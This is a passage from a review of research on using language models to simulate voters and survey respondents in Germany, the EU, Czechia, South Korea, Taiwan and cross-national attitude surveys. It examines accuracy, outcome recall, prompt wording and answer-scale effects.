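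Some models were fairly stable under rewording and others shifted considerably. Ball and colleagues expected rewording to change a model's answers more when the model had no clear preference for a persona. That was true of one Llama model, but the opposite was true of one Qwen model, and they found no general rule. Researchers therefore have to test each model they use with several wordings.

The persona often made too little difference to the simulated votes. Survey respondents on the far left or far right concentrate their votes on fewer parties than respondents overall, but the Qwen model spread its support almost evenly over the six parties whichever persona it received. Further training mattered more than the persona. Most of the models that had only learned to predict text leaned towards the AfD, while the versions trained to follow instructions moved towards the CDU and the parties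 to its left. Language models therefore do not always favour the Greens or the Left.

The format of the options also affects the simulated answers. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the answers and replaced party names with letters, then checked whether each simulated person still gave the same answer. Across their four surveys, two of them German, the largest models' chance-corrected agreement was 0.27 when answers were taken from first-word probabilities and 0.74 when the models were forced to choose an option. Even with forced choice, a fair number of simulated people changed their vote when the format changed.

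### A party's hit rate and its over-prediction

Qi, Lyu and Luo found that GPT-3.5-Turbo simulated Green and Left voters poorly, and von der Heyde and colleagues found GPT-3.5 biased towards those same parties. These results sound contradictory but can both be true, because the first concerns the hit rate and the second the total. Take 1,000 voters, 100 of whom voted Green, and three models:

| Model | People predicted to vote Green | Real Green voters among them | Hit rate | Precision | Simulated Green share (real: 10%) |
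|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 40 | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| Q | 160 | 40 | 40% | 25% | 16% |
| R | 160 | 90 | 90% | 56% | 16% |

Model Q misses most Green voters and still makes the Greens far too strong, because it gives them 120 people who voted for someone else. The three quantities are tied together:

simulated share / real share = hit rate / precision

A model over-predicts a party whenever its hit rate is higher than its precision, even if both are low.

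GPT-3.5's F1 scores also put limits on its hit rates. It over-predicted the Greens and the Left, so its hit rates for them must be higher than their F1 scores of 52% and 45%. It under-predicted the AfD, so its hit rate for that party must be below 33%. A Green hit rate of, say, 60% would fit both studies, since it is well short of the 80% that Qi, Lyu and Luo found for the larger parties. But they also report a score above 0.80 for the AfD, which no definition can reconcile with a hit rate below 33%.

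A different election year may play some part, but it isn't needed to explain the difference. The AfD's simulated vote share went from too small to three times too large when Holtdirk and colleagues used GPT-4o with respondents from the same 2017 survey. The personas are a more likely explanation. If Qi, Lyu and Luo's personas emphasised ideology, or stated a party for most AfD voters, the model would have identified many more of those voters. When von der Heyde and colleagues later simulated the 2024 European elections, they also found that good predictions required detailed information about attitudes.

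The two studies also used different prompt wording and different models. Von der Heyde and colleagues had an older version of GPT-3.5 complete a first-person German sentence, while the one prompt that Qi, Lyu and Luo print is in English and addresses GPT-3.5-Turbo as a citizen. Ball and colleagues' results suggest that either difference could shift simulated votes between parties. Nobody seems to have run both prompts on the same respondents, so the disagreement about AfD voters remains unexplained.

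## Simulations of elections in other countries

Comparing the United States with Germany cannot show whether language or the party system makes Americans easier to simulate. Most of the elections in those tests were also over before the models finished training. The 2024 European Parliament election was a better test on both counts, because voters in 27 countries elected the same body in the same week, and German researchers collected simulated votes before anyone knew the results. The forecasts were poor nearly everywhere. A simulation of a past Czech election came much closer to the actual result, but that result was very probably in the models' training data.

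### The 2024 European Parliament election

For *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde and colleagues built personas from 26,047 eligible voters who had answered the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, in May and June 2023. Each persona gave a person's age, gender, education, occupation, social class and type of residence. It also included their interest in politics, left-right position, trust in the EU and view on whether the EU should take more decisions, but not their party identification. The prompt named the main parties in the person's country and asked whether the person would vote and, if so, for which party. The researchers applied the survey's weights, totalled the answers for each country and compared them with the official results.

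The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo did with full personas and English prompts.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average turnout | 83% predicted, 49% actual |
| Winning party correct | 11 of 27 countries |
| Parties placed in the correct rank | 8% on average, 0% in the median country |
| Average error in party vote shares | 7 to 15 points |

These results are bad even compared with simple baselines. Randomly ordering ten parties puts one of them, or 10%, in its correct rank on average. The German prompt listed nine parties and a category for the rest. Giving each of these ten options an equal share would have missed the German result by about 6 points on average, a smaller error than the lowest in GPT-4-Turbo's range.

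The errors were larger for parties other than the Greens and the left. In Germany, the model predicted too few votes for the far right, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024), a notice published three days after the election. GPT-3.5 had also underestimated the AfD's vote in the 2017 German election.

Predicted turnout varied less between countries than real turnout did, and the predictions were most accurate where many people vote. A model with no information about either country could predict about 83% everywhere and be nearly right for Belgium, where 89% voted, but more than 60 points too high for Croatia, where 21% did. Belgium has compulsory voting, but von der Heyde and colleagues found that this was irrelevant to the model's predictions. The actual turnout figure of 49% is an average over countries.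 Across the EU as a whole, 51% of people voted, according to the European Parliament's *EU Post-Electoral Survey 2024* (2024).

Simulated turnout and vote shares were both closer to the actual results in Western countries with widely used languages than in Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. Low participation in much of Eastern Europe must partly explain the larger turnout errors. The larger vote-share errors could have several causes. The training text probably contains less about these countries, their parties come and go more quickly, and left-right position may predict votes less well there. Six of the eleven formerly communist EU members have a Slavic official language, so comparing them with Hungary, Romania and the Baltic states could in principle separate the effects of region and language. However, the test would be weak because there are so few countries.

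The cause can hardly be English or a two-party system, because almost all of the 27 countries have neither. The exceptions are Ireland, which is English-speaking but has several parties, and Malta, where two parties took about 97% of the vote in the 2022 general election. English is an official language in Malta, but most people there speak Maltese at home. Accuracy in these two countries would help test Qi, Lyu and Luo's conclusion, but von der Heyde and colleagues' March 2025 presentation of their results does not single out either.

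### Native-language prompts and shorter personas

Von der Heyde and colleagues repeated the simulation with prompts in each country's own language (German, French, Polish, Swedish and Slovak). GPT-4-Turbo predicted turnout less accurately with these prompts than with English ones, except in Poland, where its predictions were already bad. English prompts gave more accurate vote shares for Germany and Sweden, and slightly less accurate ones for France and Poland.

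English prompts probably did not cause the poor results in Eastern Europe, because Polish prompts improved the simulated vote shares only slightly and did not improve turnout at all. However, a native-language prompt may give the model better access to local knowledge while making the instructions harder to follow, and these two effects could roughly cancel out.

Without the four attitudes, predictions of both turnout and vote shares were even worse in every prompt language. The errors in vote shares also varied less, which von der Heyde and colleagues see as a possible sign of systematic error. A model that predicts the same few parties whenever it has little information would produce this pattern. Even the full personas lacked party identification, the most useful item in the American and German tests, so some of the error probably comes from the survey and would have affected any method.

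Two other models did no better overall. Meta's Llama 3.1 overestimated turnout by even more, again with the largest errors in Eastern Europe, although its vote shares were less biased. Native-language prompts made its predictions even worse. Mistral 7B, a small French model, could not do the task. It either replied that the vote was difficult to predict with certainty or exceeded the length limit despite being asked for a short answer.

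### The Czech parliamentary election of 2021

Another study produced good totals for a country with a Slavic language and many parties. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) simulated 3,880 Czech adults with four OpenAI models. The personas, written in Czech and in the first person, gave gender, age, education, region, district, size of municipality, employment, household income, perceived living standard and interest in politics, but not party identification or ideology. Neruda and colleagues deliberately left out the survey answers about issues such as NATO and the war in Ukraine.

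The models did not have to pick a party. For each persona they returned the probability that the person voted and, if so, the probability of each of nine options. Neruda and colleagues call their way of adding these up "soft voting":

weight of a person's vote for a party = probability of voting × probability of choosing that party

A party's simulated share is the sum of its weights over all respondents, divided by the same sum for all parties together.

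Suppose, for example, that 100 people have identical personas, and 40 of them vote for ANO, the populist party of Andrej Babiš, 35 for the centre-right coalition SPOLU and 25 for other parties. A model that must name one party is right most often if it always names ANO, but ANO then gets 100% of the group's simulated votes. A model that returns probabilities can give 40%, 35% and 25%, which matches how the group voted. GPT-4-Turbo had to name one party in the European study, which probably explains part of its large errors.

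The best models missed the official Czech vote shares by about 2.5 percentage points on average. The GPT-4o models were about as accurate as the polls that three Czech agencies conducted in late summer 2021. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61% of respondents no chance of having voted, and it returned no party preferences for nearly all of those respondents.

The simulation also recovered the two blocs of Czech politics. In GPT-4o's output, support for SPOLU correlated with support for PirSTAN, an alliance of Pirates and mayors (0.76). Support for ANO correlated positively with support for the far-right SPD (0.65) and the Communists (0.53), and negatively with support for PirSTAN (−0.81). Neruda and colleagues compared these correlations with a Czech panel survey that followed the same voters through the campaign. According to the survey, about 370,000 people moved from PirSTAN to SPOLU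 near the end, about 200,000 came to ANO from smaller parties including the SPD and the Communists, and almost nobody switched between ANO and PirSTAN.

### Outcome recall

The main objection to the Czech result is that the models may have learned the election outcome in training. Their training data extended to October 2023 or June 2024, at least two years after the election. When Neruda and colleagues asked for the national result directly, with no persona, GPT-4.1 was off by only 0.5 points on average, a fifth of the error of the best simulation. They accept that the model was effectively retrieving the outcome.

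Soft voting makes outcome recall a more serious problem. A model could ignore the persona and return the official result, with 28% for SPOLU, 27% for ANO and so on, for every respondent. If it also gave everyone the same chance of voting, the simulated total would match the election perfectly, even though the model had not distinguished between respondents. A model that has to name one party cannot do this so easily, because it would have to name different parties for different people in the right proportions. Neruda and colleagues note that the smaller models drifted towards population averages, which could result from partial recall or from a failure to use the persona.

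Simply repeating the 2017 result, with the parties that later formed alliances added together, would have been about as accurate as the simulation, with an average error of about 2.5 points.

Still, the models were not just repeating the result from their training data, since their estimates would then have been closer to it. Their probabilities changed with every item in the persona, most of all with education and age. The American simulations by Li and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues were also sometimes far off for elections in the training data, though it is hard to say how much this applies to Czech prompts that ask for probabilities.

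Neruda and colleagues reply that the personas add structure. A direct question yields one national distribution, while the simulation yields 3,880 different ones, which a researcher can break down by region or use to see which parties appeal to the same people. A researcher can also change one trait, such as interest in politics, while holding the others constant, and see how the probabilities change. They describe the method as a way to explore what a model has learned about Czech society and say it is not meant for forecasting.

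This is a reasonable defence of a more modest claim, but the structure then needs to be tested separately. Most of the evidence for it concerns relationships between parties, which Czech newspapers discuss at length, and does not show that the models gave individual respondents the right probabilities. Neruda and colleagues could have measured individual-level accuracy, because the survey recorded how each respondent claimed to have voted, but they report no agreement score or kappa. The proposal to vary one trait at a time is especially open to doubt because it relies on the model's estimate of what each trait contributes. Bisbee and colleagues found the worst errors in these estimates, as Neruda and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations.

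### Forecasts and reconstructions

To reconstruct a past election, a model needs to have learned from its training text how different kinds of people voted. A forecast also requires that those patterns still hold and that the model allow for new parties, new issues and changes in who turns out. The list of German parties in 2024 included the BSW, which Sahra Wagenknecht and other former members of the Left founded that January. It won about 6% of the vote. The Eurobarometer respondents were interviewed half a year before the party existed, and a model trained on earlier text could have learned very little about who would support it.

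A model can therefore forecast an election poorly even if it has good information about how the country's voters behaved a few years ago, and reconstructing a past election well does not show that it could have forecast that election. The gap between the European and Czech errors cannot be attributed only to the difference between forecasting and reconstruction, because the two studies also differed in the kind of election, the age of the survey and whether the model had to name one party.

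Testing a model on an election held after its training ended rules out recall. *FlockVote* (2025) did this with the American election of 2024. Its main model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max dated April 2024, voted as 1,000 simulated people in each of the seven swing states. It predicted that Donald Trump would win six of them and lose Nevada by 0.17 points. Trump won all seven. But the paper appeared a year after the vote, and researchers who know a result can, even unintentionally, choose the prompts and settings that reproduce it. Only predictions made in advance, like those of von der Heyde and colleagues or the American forecast by Jiang and colleagues, rule out both recall and this kind of selection.

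Recall probably matters much more for aggregate accuracy than for individual accuracy. A model may have learned how many votes the AfD won in 2017, but it can't infer from that total alone which respondents voted for the party. Consistent with this, Ahnert and colleagues found that German votes were no harder to predict for 2025 than for 2017.

### English-speaking countries with several parties

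There is almost no evidence on English-speaking countries with several parties. The European data include Ireland, but no separate figure for it has been published. A brief search found no study that simulates how Britons or Canadians vote, and none of the election studies described so far covers Australia or New Zealand.

In the nearest case, Rakovics and Rakovics, in *Exploring the potential and limitations of large language models as virtual respondents*, simulated a political attitude, namely how interested people in Britain, France and Hungary said they were in politics. Britain counts as a multiparty country by votes, since Labour and the Conservatives together took only about 57% of the vote in 2024. The real answers came from the European Social Survey, and the personas included age, gender, education and left-right position. All prompts were in English so that prompt language would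 not cause differences between the countries. The researchers tested four models, with and without five examples of real respondents and their answers.

| | Britain | France | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | Mixtral |
| Sum of differences between real and simulated shares | 30.5 points | 33.5 points | 50.1 points |
| Simulated answers that would have to change | 15% | 17% | 25% |

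Britain is barely ahead of France, and Hungary is well behind both. This is what we would expect if being a large Western country with plenty of text about it mattered more than speaking English. However, the comparison uses a single question with four answer options, and the table shows only the best of several set-ups in each country. In all three countries, the models did worst when they were given no examples, and most of the election studies gave them none.

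Australia and Canada, two of the missing countries, would make particularly good test cases. Australians rank the candidates on their ballot, and officials publish both the first preferences for all parties and a final split between Labor and the conservative Coalition. A researcher could therefore simulate the same people once with many parties and once with two, without changing the language or the country. In Canada, a researcher could compare languages within the same election, since French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians both vote in federal elections. The Bloc Québécois would complicate this comparison because it stands only in Quebec.

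### Two main camps in South Korea

There is one substantial study of elections between two main camps outside the English-speaking world. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, Kang (2026) simulated six South Korean elections between 2017 and 2025. Kang used Qwen3 from Alibaba, EXAONE from the Korean company LG, and small versions of Llama and DeepSeek-R1. The 5,000 simulated voters matched the 2020 census in age, sex, province, education and marital status. Each also had a political orientation, which Kang drew from a Korean social survey and adjusted so that 26% were conservative, 48% moderate and 26% progressive. The Korean-language prompts described the candidates and asked for a short justification and a vote.

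The presidential elections of 2017 and 2022 are useful to compare because they differed in the number of serious candidates. In 2022 there were essentially two, who finished 0.73 points apart. In 2017 there were five, and Ahn Cheol-soo, who came third, won 21.4%. The first two columns of figures are Kang's average errors per candidate. The last two, calculated from them using five candidates for 2017 and three for 2022, show roughly how many of the simulated votes would have to go to someone else to match the real result.

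| | Average error, 2017 | Average error, 2022 | Misplaced votes, 2017 | Misplaced votes, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 13.3 points | 2.1 points | 33% | 3% |
| EXAONE | 12.5 points | 6.4 points | 31% | 10% |
| Llama | 13.1 points | 13.6 points | 33% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 points | 20.7 points | 20% | 31% |

Average error per candidate was lower in the two-camp election of 2022 for two models, about the same for Llama and much higher for DeepSeek-R1. The mean across the four models hardly changed, from 11.7 points in the more crowded election to 10.7 in 2022. But this measure makes a model look more accurate in a crowded race, because the same number of misplaced votes is divided among more candidates. The share of misplaced votes was lower in 2022 for three of the four models, and the mean fell from about 29% to 16%. This is some support for the idea that contests between two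 camps are easier to simulate in any language, but it comes from one pair of elections, and its strength again depends on the measure used.

Qwen3's error of 2.1 points in 2022 is the most striking number in the study, and it is worth less than it seems. A guess of 50% for each main candidate and nothing for the third would have been off by 2.0 points. Kang's prompt pushed the simulation towards such a result. In early trials almost all moderates had voted progressive, so Kang told them that they had voted for both camps in the past and should weigh the candidates evenly. The national totals then follow almost entirely from how the model divides the moderates. Assume that all progressives and no conservatives vote for the progressive candidate. In 2022, 45% of Qwen3's moderates did so too, which gives

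26 + 0.45 × 48 = 47.6%

Qwen3 gave exactly this share to the progressive, Lee Jae-myung. The same calculation comes within 0.3 points of the simulated progressive share in 2017, when 95% of the simulated moderates voted progressive, and in 2025, when 74% did. An even split among moderates happened to be close to the truth in 2022. In 2017 the model gave nearly all of them to the winner, Moon Jae-in, who won 71% of the simulated vote and 41% of the real one.

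The instructions improved the simulations overall. With a bare prompt that gave only demographic facts, Qwen3 and EXAONE were off by 36.8 points on average over five elections, compared with 7.1 points with the full method. The models predicted the right winner just as often with the bare prompt, in seven cases out of ten, because they mostly predicted progressive landslides and progressives won four of the five elections.

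The 2025 election comes closest to a test in which the models could not recall the result, because Qwen3, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 came out before the vote that June. The errors ranged from 7.1 to 18.8 points. Qwen3 gave Lee Jae-myung 61.3%, but he won 49.4%. EXAONE gave his conservative opponent 58.4%, but he won 41.2%, so EXAONE predicted the wrong winner even though LG trained it on a great deal of Korean text. Its average error over the five elections was 7.8 points, slightly more than Qwen3's 6.5, so a model made for the local language has no clear advantage here. In the 2022 regional elections, however, EXAONE predicted 15 of the 17 winners correctly, while the other three models predicted 8 to 13.

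The models also underestimated regional differences in South Korea, where the south-east votes heavily conservative and the south-west heavily progressive. In the parliamentary elections of 2020 and 2024, they underestimated the winner by an average of 25 to 32 points in the most partisan of these regions, even though each persona included where the person lived. GPT-4o exaggerated such regional differences in Jiang and colleagues' American simulation, but the prompt had told it to consider each state's voting history, so the contrast may be due more to the prompts than to the two countries.

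### The third candidate

Kang also looked into why Ahn Cheol-soo got so few votes in the 2017 simulation, where Qwen3 gave him 0.9%. The models' written justifications suggest that the cause differed between models. EXAONE mentioned Ahn for only 0.7% of the simulated voters, but nearly all of those voted for him. Qwen3 mentioned him for 10.6%, but only about 7% of those voted for him.

Kang then rewrote the scenario for Qwen3. The new version listed Ahn first, described his pledges as fully as those of the two main candidates, and presented the election as a three-way race, as polls had at the time. Ahn's share rose to 18.8%, and the average error fell from 13.3 to 5.1 points. Outcome recall cannot be the main reason the model underestimated him in the first version, because its training data was the same both times. But this fix would be hard to use in a real forecast, because Kang knew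 that Ahn had won 21.4%, and a forecaster has to decide how much emphasis to give a third candidate without knowing the result.

Models can apparently also overestimate a third candidate's support. Kang's main simulations of the 2025 election left out Lee Jun-seok, a conservative outsider who won 8.3% of the vote. When Kang added him to the ballot, his simulated share was 13.8% with Llama, 25.0% with EXAONE and 31.8% with DeepSeek-R1. Models therefore do not always reduce a contest to two candidates, but their estimates for a third are unreliable, which alone would make multiparty elections harder to simulate in any language.

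### Taiwan and presidential run-offs

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models part of each respondent's answers to a survey on Taiwan's 2024 election and had them predict 14 others, which did not include the vote. The study is therefore not a second test of vote prediction in a two-party democracy, which Taiwan is sometimes thought to be. The closest question asked which party would do most to improve welfare. The models got 67% of these answers right on average, about the same as a random forest trained on other respondents (66%). They were much less accurate on how much people liked the governing party (30%) and the opposition candidate Hou Yu-ih (25%), partly because those answers used a scale from 0 to 10. Over all 14 questions, the best model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always giving the most common answer.

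The welfare item is a poor substitute for a vote. The persona included party identification, which, as Ku and colleagues point out, nearly determines the answer. A third candidate also won more than a quarter of the presidential vote, so the election was not a two-way contest.

Presidential run-offs would be a cleaner test, but none of the election studies described so far simulates one. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) had models vote in two-candidate contests in several European countries, but it measured the models' own preference for the left and did not compare simulated voters with real ones.

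A two-round election could help show whether models are more accurate when there are fewer candidates. On April 10, 2022, French voters chose among twelve presidential candidates, and two weeks later they chose between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen. A researcher with a survey that covers both rounds could give a model the same personas for each, so that the people, language and training text stay the same and only the ballot changes. If kappa were much higher for the second round, the number of candidates would be the most likely reason. The second round might be harder to simulate in one respect, though, because supporters of the ten eliminated candidates had to vote for someone else or stay at home.

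## Attitude surveys across many countries

Attitude surveys such as the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey cover far more countries than the election studies do. Few of their questions involve a choice between parties, so they reveal little about party systems, but they can show whether models simulate Western or English-speaking countries more accurately. They also suggest an explanation other than language for models' greater accuracy on the United States. On some measures Americans are close to the world average, and a model that gives much the same answer for every country will be most accurate for countries near that average.

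### Opinions without a persona

Much of the evidence that models lean towards the West comes from tests without personas. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues found that the default answers of Anthropic's Claude were closer to some countries' survey answers than to others'. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with values data from 107 countries and territories, and found that the models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to Wang's summary, naming a country in the prompt changed the answers in both studies but did not remove the errors.

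Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, 144 opinion questions and 66 countries and regions. Each model stated a percentage for every answer option. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86, but the published country figures are mostly for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The last column below converts DeepSeek-R1's scores into the average distance that answers would have to move on a four-option question.

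| | Score | Steps on a four-option scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.897 | 0.31 |
| Chile | 0.895 | 0.32 |
| Germany | 0.854 | 0.44 |
| China | 0.817 | 0.55 |
| Myanmar | 0.788 | 0.64 |
| Egypt | 0.786 | 0.64 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models are closest to English- and Spanish-speaking countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile. They attribute this to the amount of English and Spanish text on the internet. However, Slovakia and Mongolia were also among the six closest, and Liu and colleagues accept that the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation.

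The researchers also scored the average of all countries' answers as a prediction for each country. For the United States, this worldwide average did almost exactly as well as DeepSeek-R1, so the highest score in the table requires no special knowledge of Americans. The average did better than the model for Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia. Clearer evidence of a tilt toward developed countries is that DeepSeek-R1 beat the average for some of them but fell short of it for most developing countries, including Egypt, Libya and Myanmar.

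A model can also seem close to a country's opinion merely because the country's people are divided. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 39 models and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter (A, B, C and so on). All the models favoured the letter A, the smaller ones strongly. The researchers then asked each question with the options in many different orders and averaged the results. Averaged this way, the answers of models trained only to predict text split almost evenly among the options, whatever the question. The same drift towards random answers appears in the published version, which covers 43 models.

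A model that always splits its answers evenly between yes and no would score 0.95 on Liu and colleagues' measure for a country divided 55 to 45, and 0.60 for a country divided 90 to 10. The first score is higher only because opinion in that country is more evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this effect predicted which American groups the models seemed to represent best. It probably matters less for Liu and colleagues' results, because models trained to follow instructions varied their answers more from question to question.

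Even when a model's default answers are truly close to a country's real answers, this is not evidence that it simulates the country accurately. The default answers are a single set of percentages, so they cannot show whether the model would distinguish an old Egyptian farmer from a young Egyptian engineer. Telling GPT-5 which country to represent removed most of China's disadvantage relative to Germany, but averaged over all eight models, Germany's lead barely changed, from 0.028 to 0.025. A country's initial disadvantage may therefore persist with some models and mostly disappear with others.

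### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

The largest test of individual-level accuracy across countries concerns well-being. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They gave four models a persona for each person, with the country and up to 46 other facts, including income, health, religion, trust in the government and how much freedom the person felt they had in life. The models then predicted the person's satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The study does not directly test how well models simulate votes, because life satisfaction is not a political question.

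For comparison, the researchers fitted a regression to 80% of the respondents and tested it on the rest. The averages and standard deviations in the table come from the preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025).

| | Average | Standard deviation | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 7.01 | 2.28 | – |
| Regression | – | – | 1.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.93 | 1.27 | 1.57 |
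| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.95 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.34 | 1.36 | between 1.57 and 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |

It is not surprising that the regression was more accurate than the language models, since it was fitted to some 51,000 real answers and they were given none. It is more worrying that Gemma, even with all those facts about each person, can hardly have done much better than guessing the average score for everyone. That guess would have produced an error of about 1.8 points if the scores followed a normal distribution, which they do not quite do.

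All four models did worst on people who were dissatisfied with their lives, and best on those who rated their satisfaction between 6 and 8. They gave too little weight to income and to the feeling of freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. All except Claude also exaggerated the benefits of education. Satisfaction rises more with income in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted nearly the same rise in both.

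The models also made countries too similar. After adjustment for income, health and other differences, satisfaction in real countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States level to 1.0 above it, while simulated countries mostly stayed within half a point of it. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than Americans in similar circumstances, but the simulated answers did not show this at all.

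Pataranutaporn and colleagues related the models' errors to national development, income per head, internet use and inequality. Errors were smaller in richer, more connected countries and larger in more unequal ones. They attribute this pattern to the training text. Wang cites the study as evidence of a "Western and English-speaking advantage", but it did not compare English-speaking countries with others, so it does not measure such an advantage.

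Their main measure cannot fully support that explanation. They first estimated how a person's income, health and other characteristics affect the size of the error, then averaged these estimates by country. A country with many poor and sick people will therefore have a high average even if the model has learned as much about it as about Sweden. They also found that the differences between countries not explained by personal characteristics were related to development for GPT, Gemma and Llama, but not for Claude.

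The best and worst countries, after the same kind of adjustment, do not suggest an advantage for English either:

| Model | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Netherlands | Ethiopia |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Netherlands | Ethiopia |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Malaysia | Ethiopia |
| Gemma 3 27B | Iraq | Mexico |

Gemma's row looks odd because its predictions were a full point too low on average. Iraqis are among the least satisfied people in the survey and Mexicans among the most satisfied, so a model that underestimates everyone's satisfaction will be nearly right about Iraq and far off about Mexico. Gemma's accuracy on Iraq is a coincidence, and it would disappear on a question where Iraqis give high answers.

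The same thing may have helped the United States. The preprint lists Canada, Germany, Japan, Myanmar and the United States as countries that the models represented accurately, and the published version describes the same five as having relatively average life satisfaction. The models simulated Myanmar's life satisfaction well, even though DeepSeek-R1's default opinions were further from Myanmar's than from almost any other country's. These two findings involve different models and questions, but it seems likely that the life satisfaction simulations were good for Myanmar because its people gave average answers.

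Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tested whether models rely more on the wording of a persona than on what actually correlates with satisfaction. They gave the models fabricated research papers reporting, for instance, that people who hear unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. Then they added related traits that the papers had not mentioned, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually as the wording shifted from resembling one trait to resembling the other, and the pattern reversed when the papers swapped the two effects. Claude's predictions changed much less. Reliance on wording is consistent with the exaggerated effect of education, which public discussion treats as a mark of success.

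Claude initially rated people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe as at least as satisfied with their lives as Americans in similar circumstances. After the researchers added a sentence telling it that average life satisfaction is lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its ratings for all four countries fell below the American level but were still too high. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, although the sentence did not mention that region.

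### The country's name in European simulations

Wang's study of thirty European countries also tested which parts of a persona make simulated country averages accurate. It used 685 respondents per country and 42 questions from the European Social Survey, about trust, immigration, health, satisfaction with the government and other subjects. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, answered in English. The full persona had twenty items, including education, income, left-right position and whether the person felt close to a party, but it did not name any party.

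For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the thirty simulated averages and the thirty real ones. The table gives this correlation for the typical question. All the simulations in the table used Qwen.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation with real country averages |
|---|---|
| Persona with sex, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| The same persona plus the country's name | 0.52 |
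| The country's name alone | 0.52 |
| Full persona with twenty items | 0.44 |
| Average of neighbouring countries, no language model | 0.55 |
| Region and national income, no language model | 0.62 |

The first figure had to be close to zero, since sex and age hardly indicate where somebody lives. Adding the country's name produced almost all of the accuracy, and the name alone worked just as well. Adding political items to the short persona slightly lowered the correlation, as did adding education, occupation and income. Wang interprets this to mean that the model uses one estimate for each country and does not adjust it for the person described.

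The neighbours' average seriously weakens the case for using such simulations. It ranked countries about as well as the model did with the country's name alone, but it was much closer to the actual values. Its typical error was 5.6% of the length of the answer scale, compared with 18% for Qwen with full personas, and it was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. It requires survey data from the neighbouring countries, which researchers usually have in Europe. In a region with few surveys, a model might still be the better option.

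Qwen's average answers were too high in all thirty countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. Finns usually report high trust and satisfaction in such surveys and Bulgarians low, so a model that gives fairly high answers for everyone will appear more accurate for Finland. The choice of measure also changes which countries seem to be simulated well. When Wang used the average distance from the real answers instead of a correlation, several Western European countries moved into the group with larger errors. The differences between countries were small, with errors ranging from 16% to 22% of the scale.

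Wang also tested the model with wrong nationalities. A German respondent, for example, might be described as Portuguese but keep the same schooling and job. The results show that the country name affects the model's answers but does not simply replace the respondent's original country. On questions with ordered numerical answers, naming the correct country raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.56. Naming the wrong country made the answers less accurate for the respondents' real country without bringing them much closer to those of the named country.

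The other items in the persona may be part of the reason. A simple program could identify the country from those items alone 29% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing. A persona labelled Portuguese but given typically German schooling therefore gives the model conflicting clues. Qu and Wang's test with Americans labelled as Japanese had the same weakness. Neither test can show whether a model's picture of a country comes from survey results or from stereotypes. But together with the effect of the name alone, Wang's test suggests that many rankings of countries by simulation accuracy compare national reputations more than simulated people.

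### Unlabelled answer scales

Qwen's reversed rankings came mostly from misreading the answer scales. European Social Survey interviewers read out the full question and show a card with labelled answers, but for 39 of the 42 questions, Wang's main prompt gave a short version and a bare range such as "1-5". For example, 1 means strong agreement and 5 strong disagreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. If a model treats 5 as the most support, it will give the most tolerant countries the highest numbers and rank the countries backwards.

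This seems to be what happened. The correlation for that question was −0.82, as strong as the highest positive correlation (0.82, for trust in the police). Adding the country's name to an otherwise full persona improved results on only one of the 13 questions whose scales ran backwards, compared with 27 of the other 29. The name gave the model useful information, but the model applied it in the wrong direction on the reversed questions.

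Wang reran 22 of the questions with both ends of the scale labelled in words. The typical correlation with real country averages rose from 0.32 to 0.65. Naming the country now helped on eight of the ten questions in the main comparison whose scales ran backward, and on all the other questions. The same effect appeared with Llama.

A low score for a country can therefore reflect a misread scale rather than a lack of knowledge about the country. The vote studies avoided this problem by naming the parties, and the life-satisfaction prompt avoided it by explaining both ends of its scale, so misreading cannot explain why Ethiopia did worse than the Netherlands. Comparisons that used unlabeled numbers need to be redone with labels before anyone draws conclusions about countries from them.

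Labels do not remove all effects of format, because the order of the options also matters. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine models with ten changes to the wording and answer options of World Values Survey questions. They call the resulting biases human-like. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues disagree on one point, because the models they tested favoured the letter A even when it was not listed first, whereas people tend to choose the first option.

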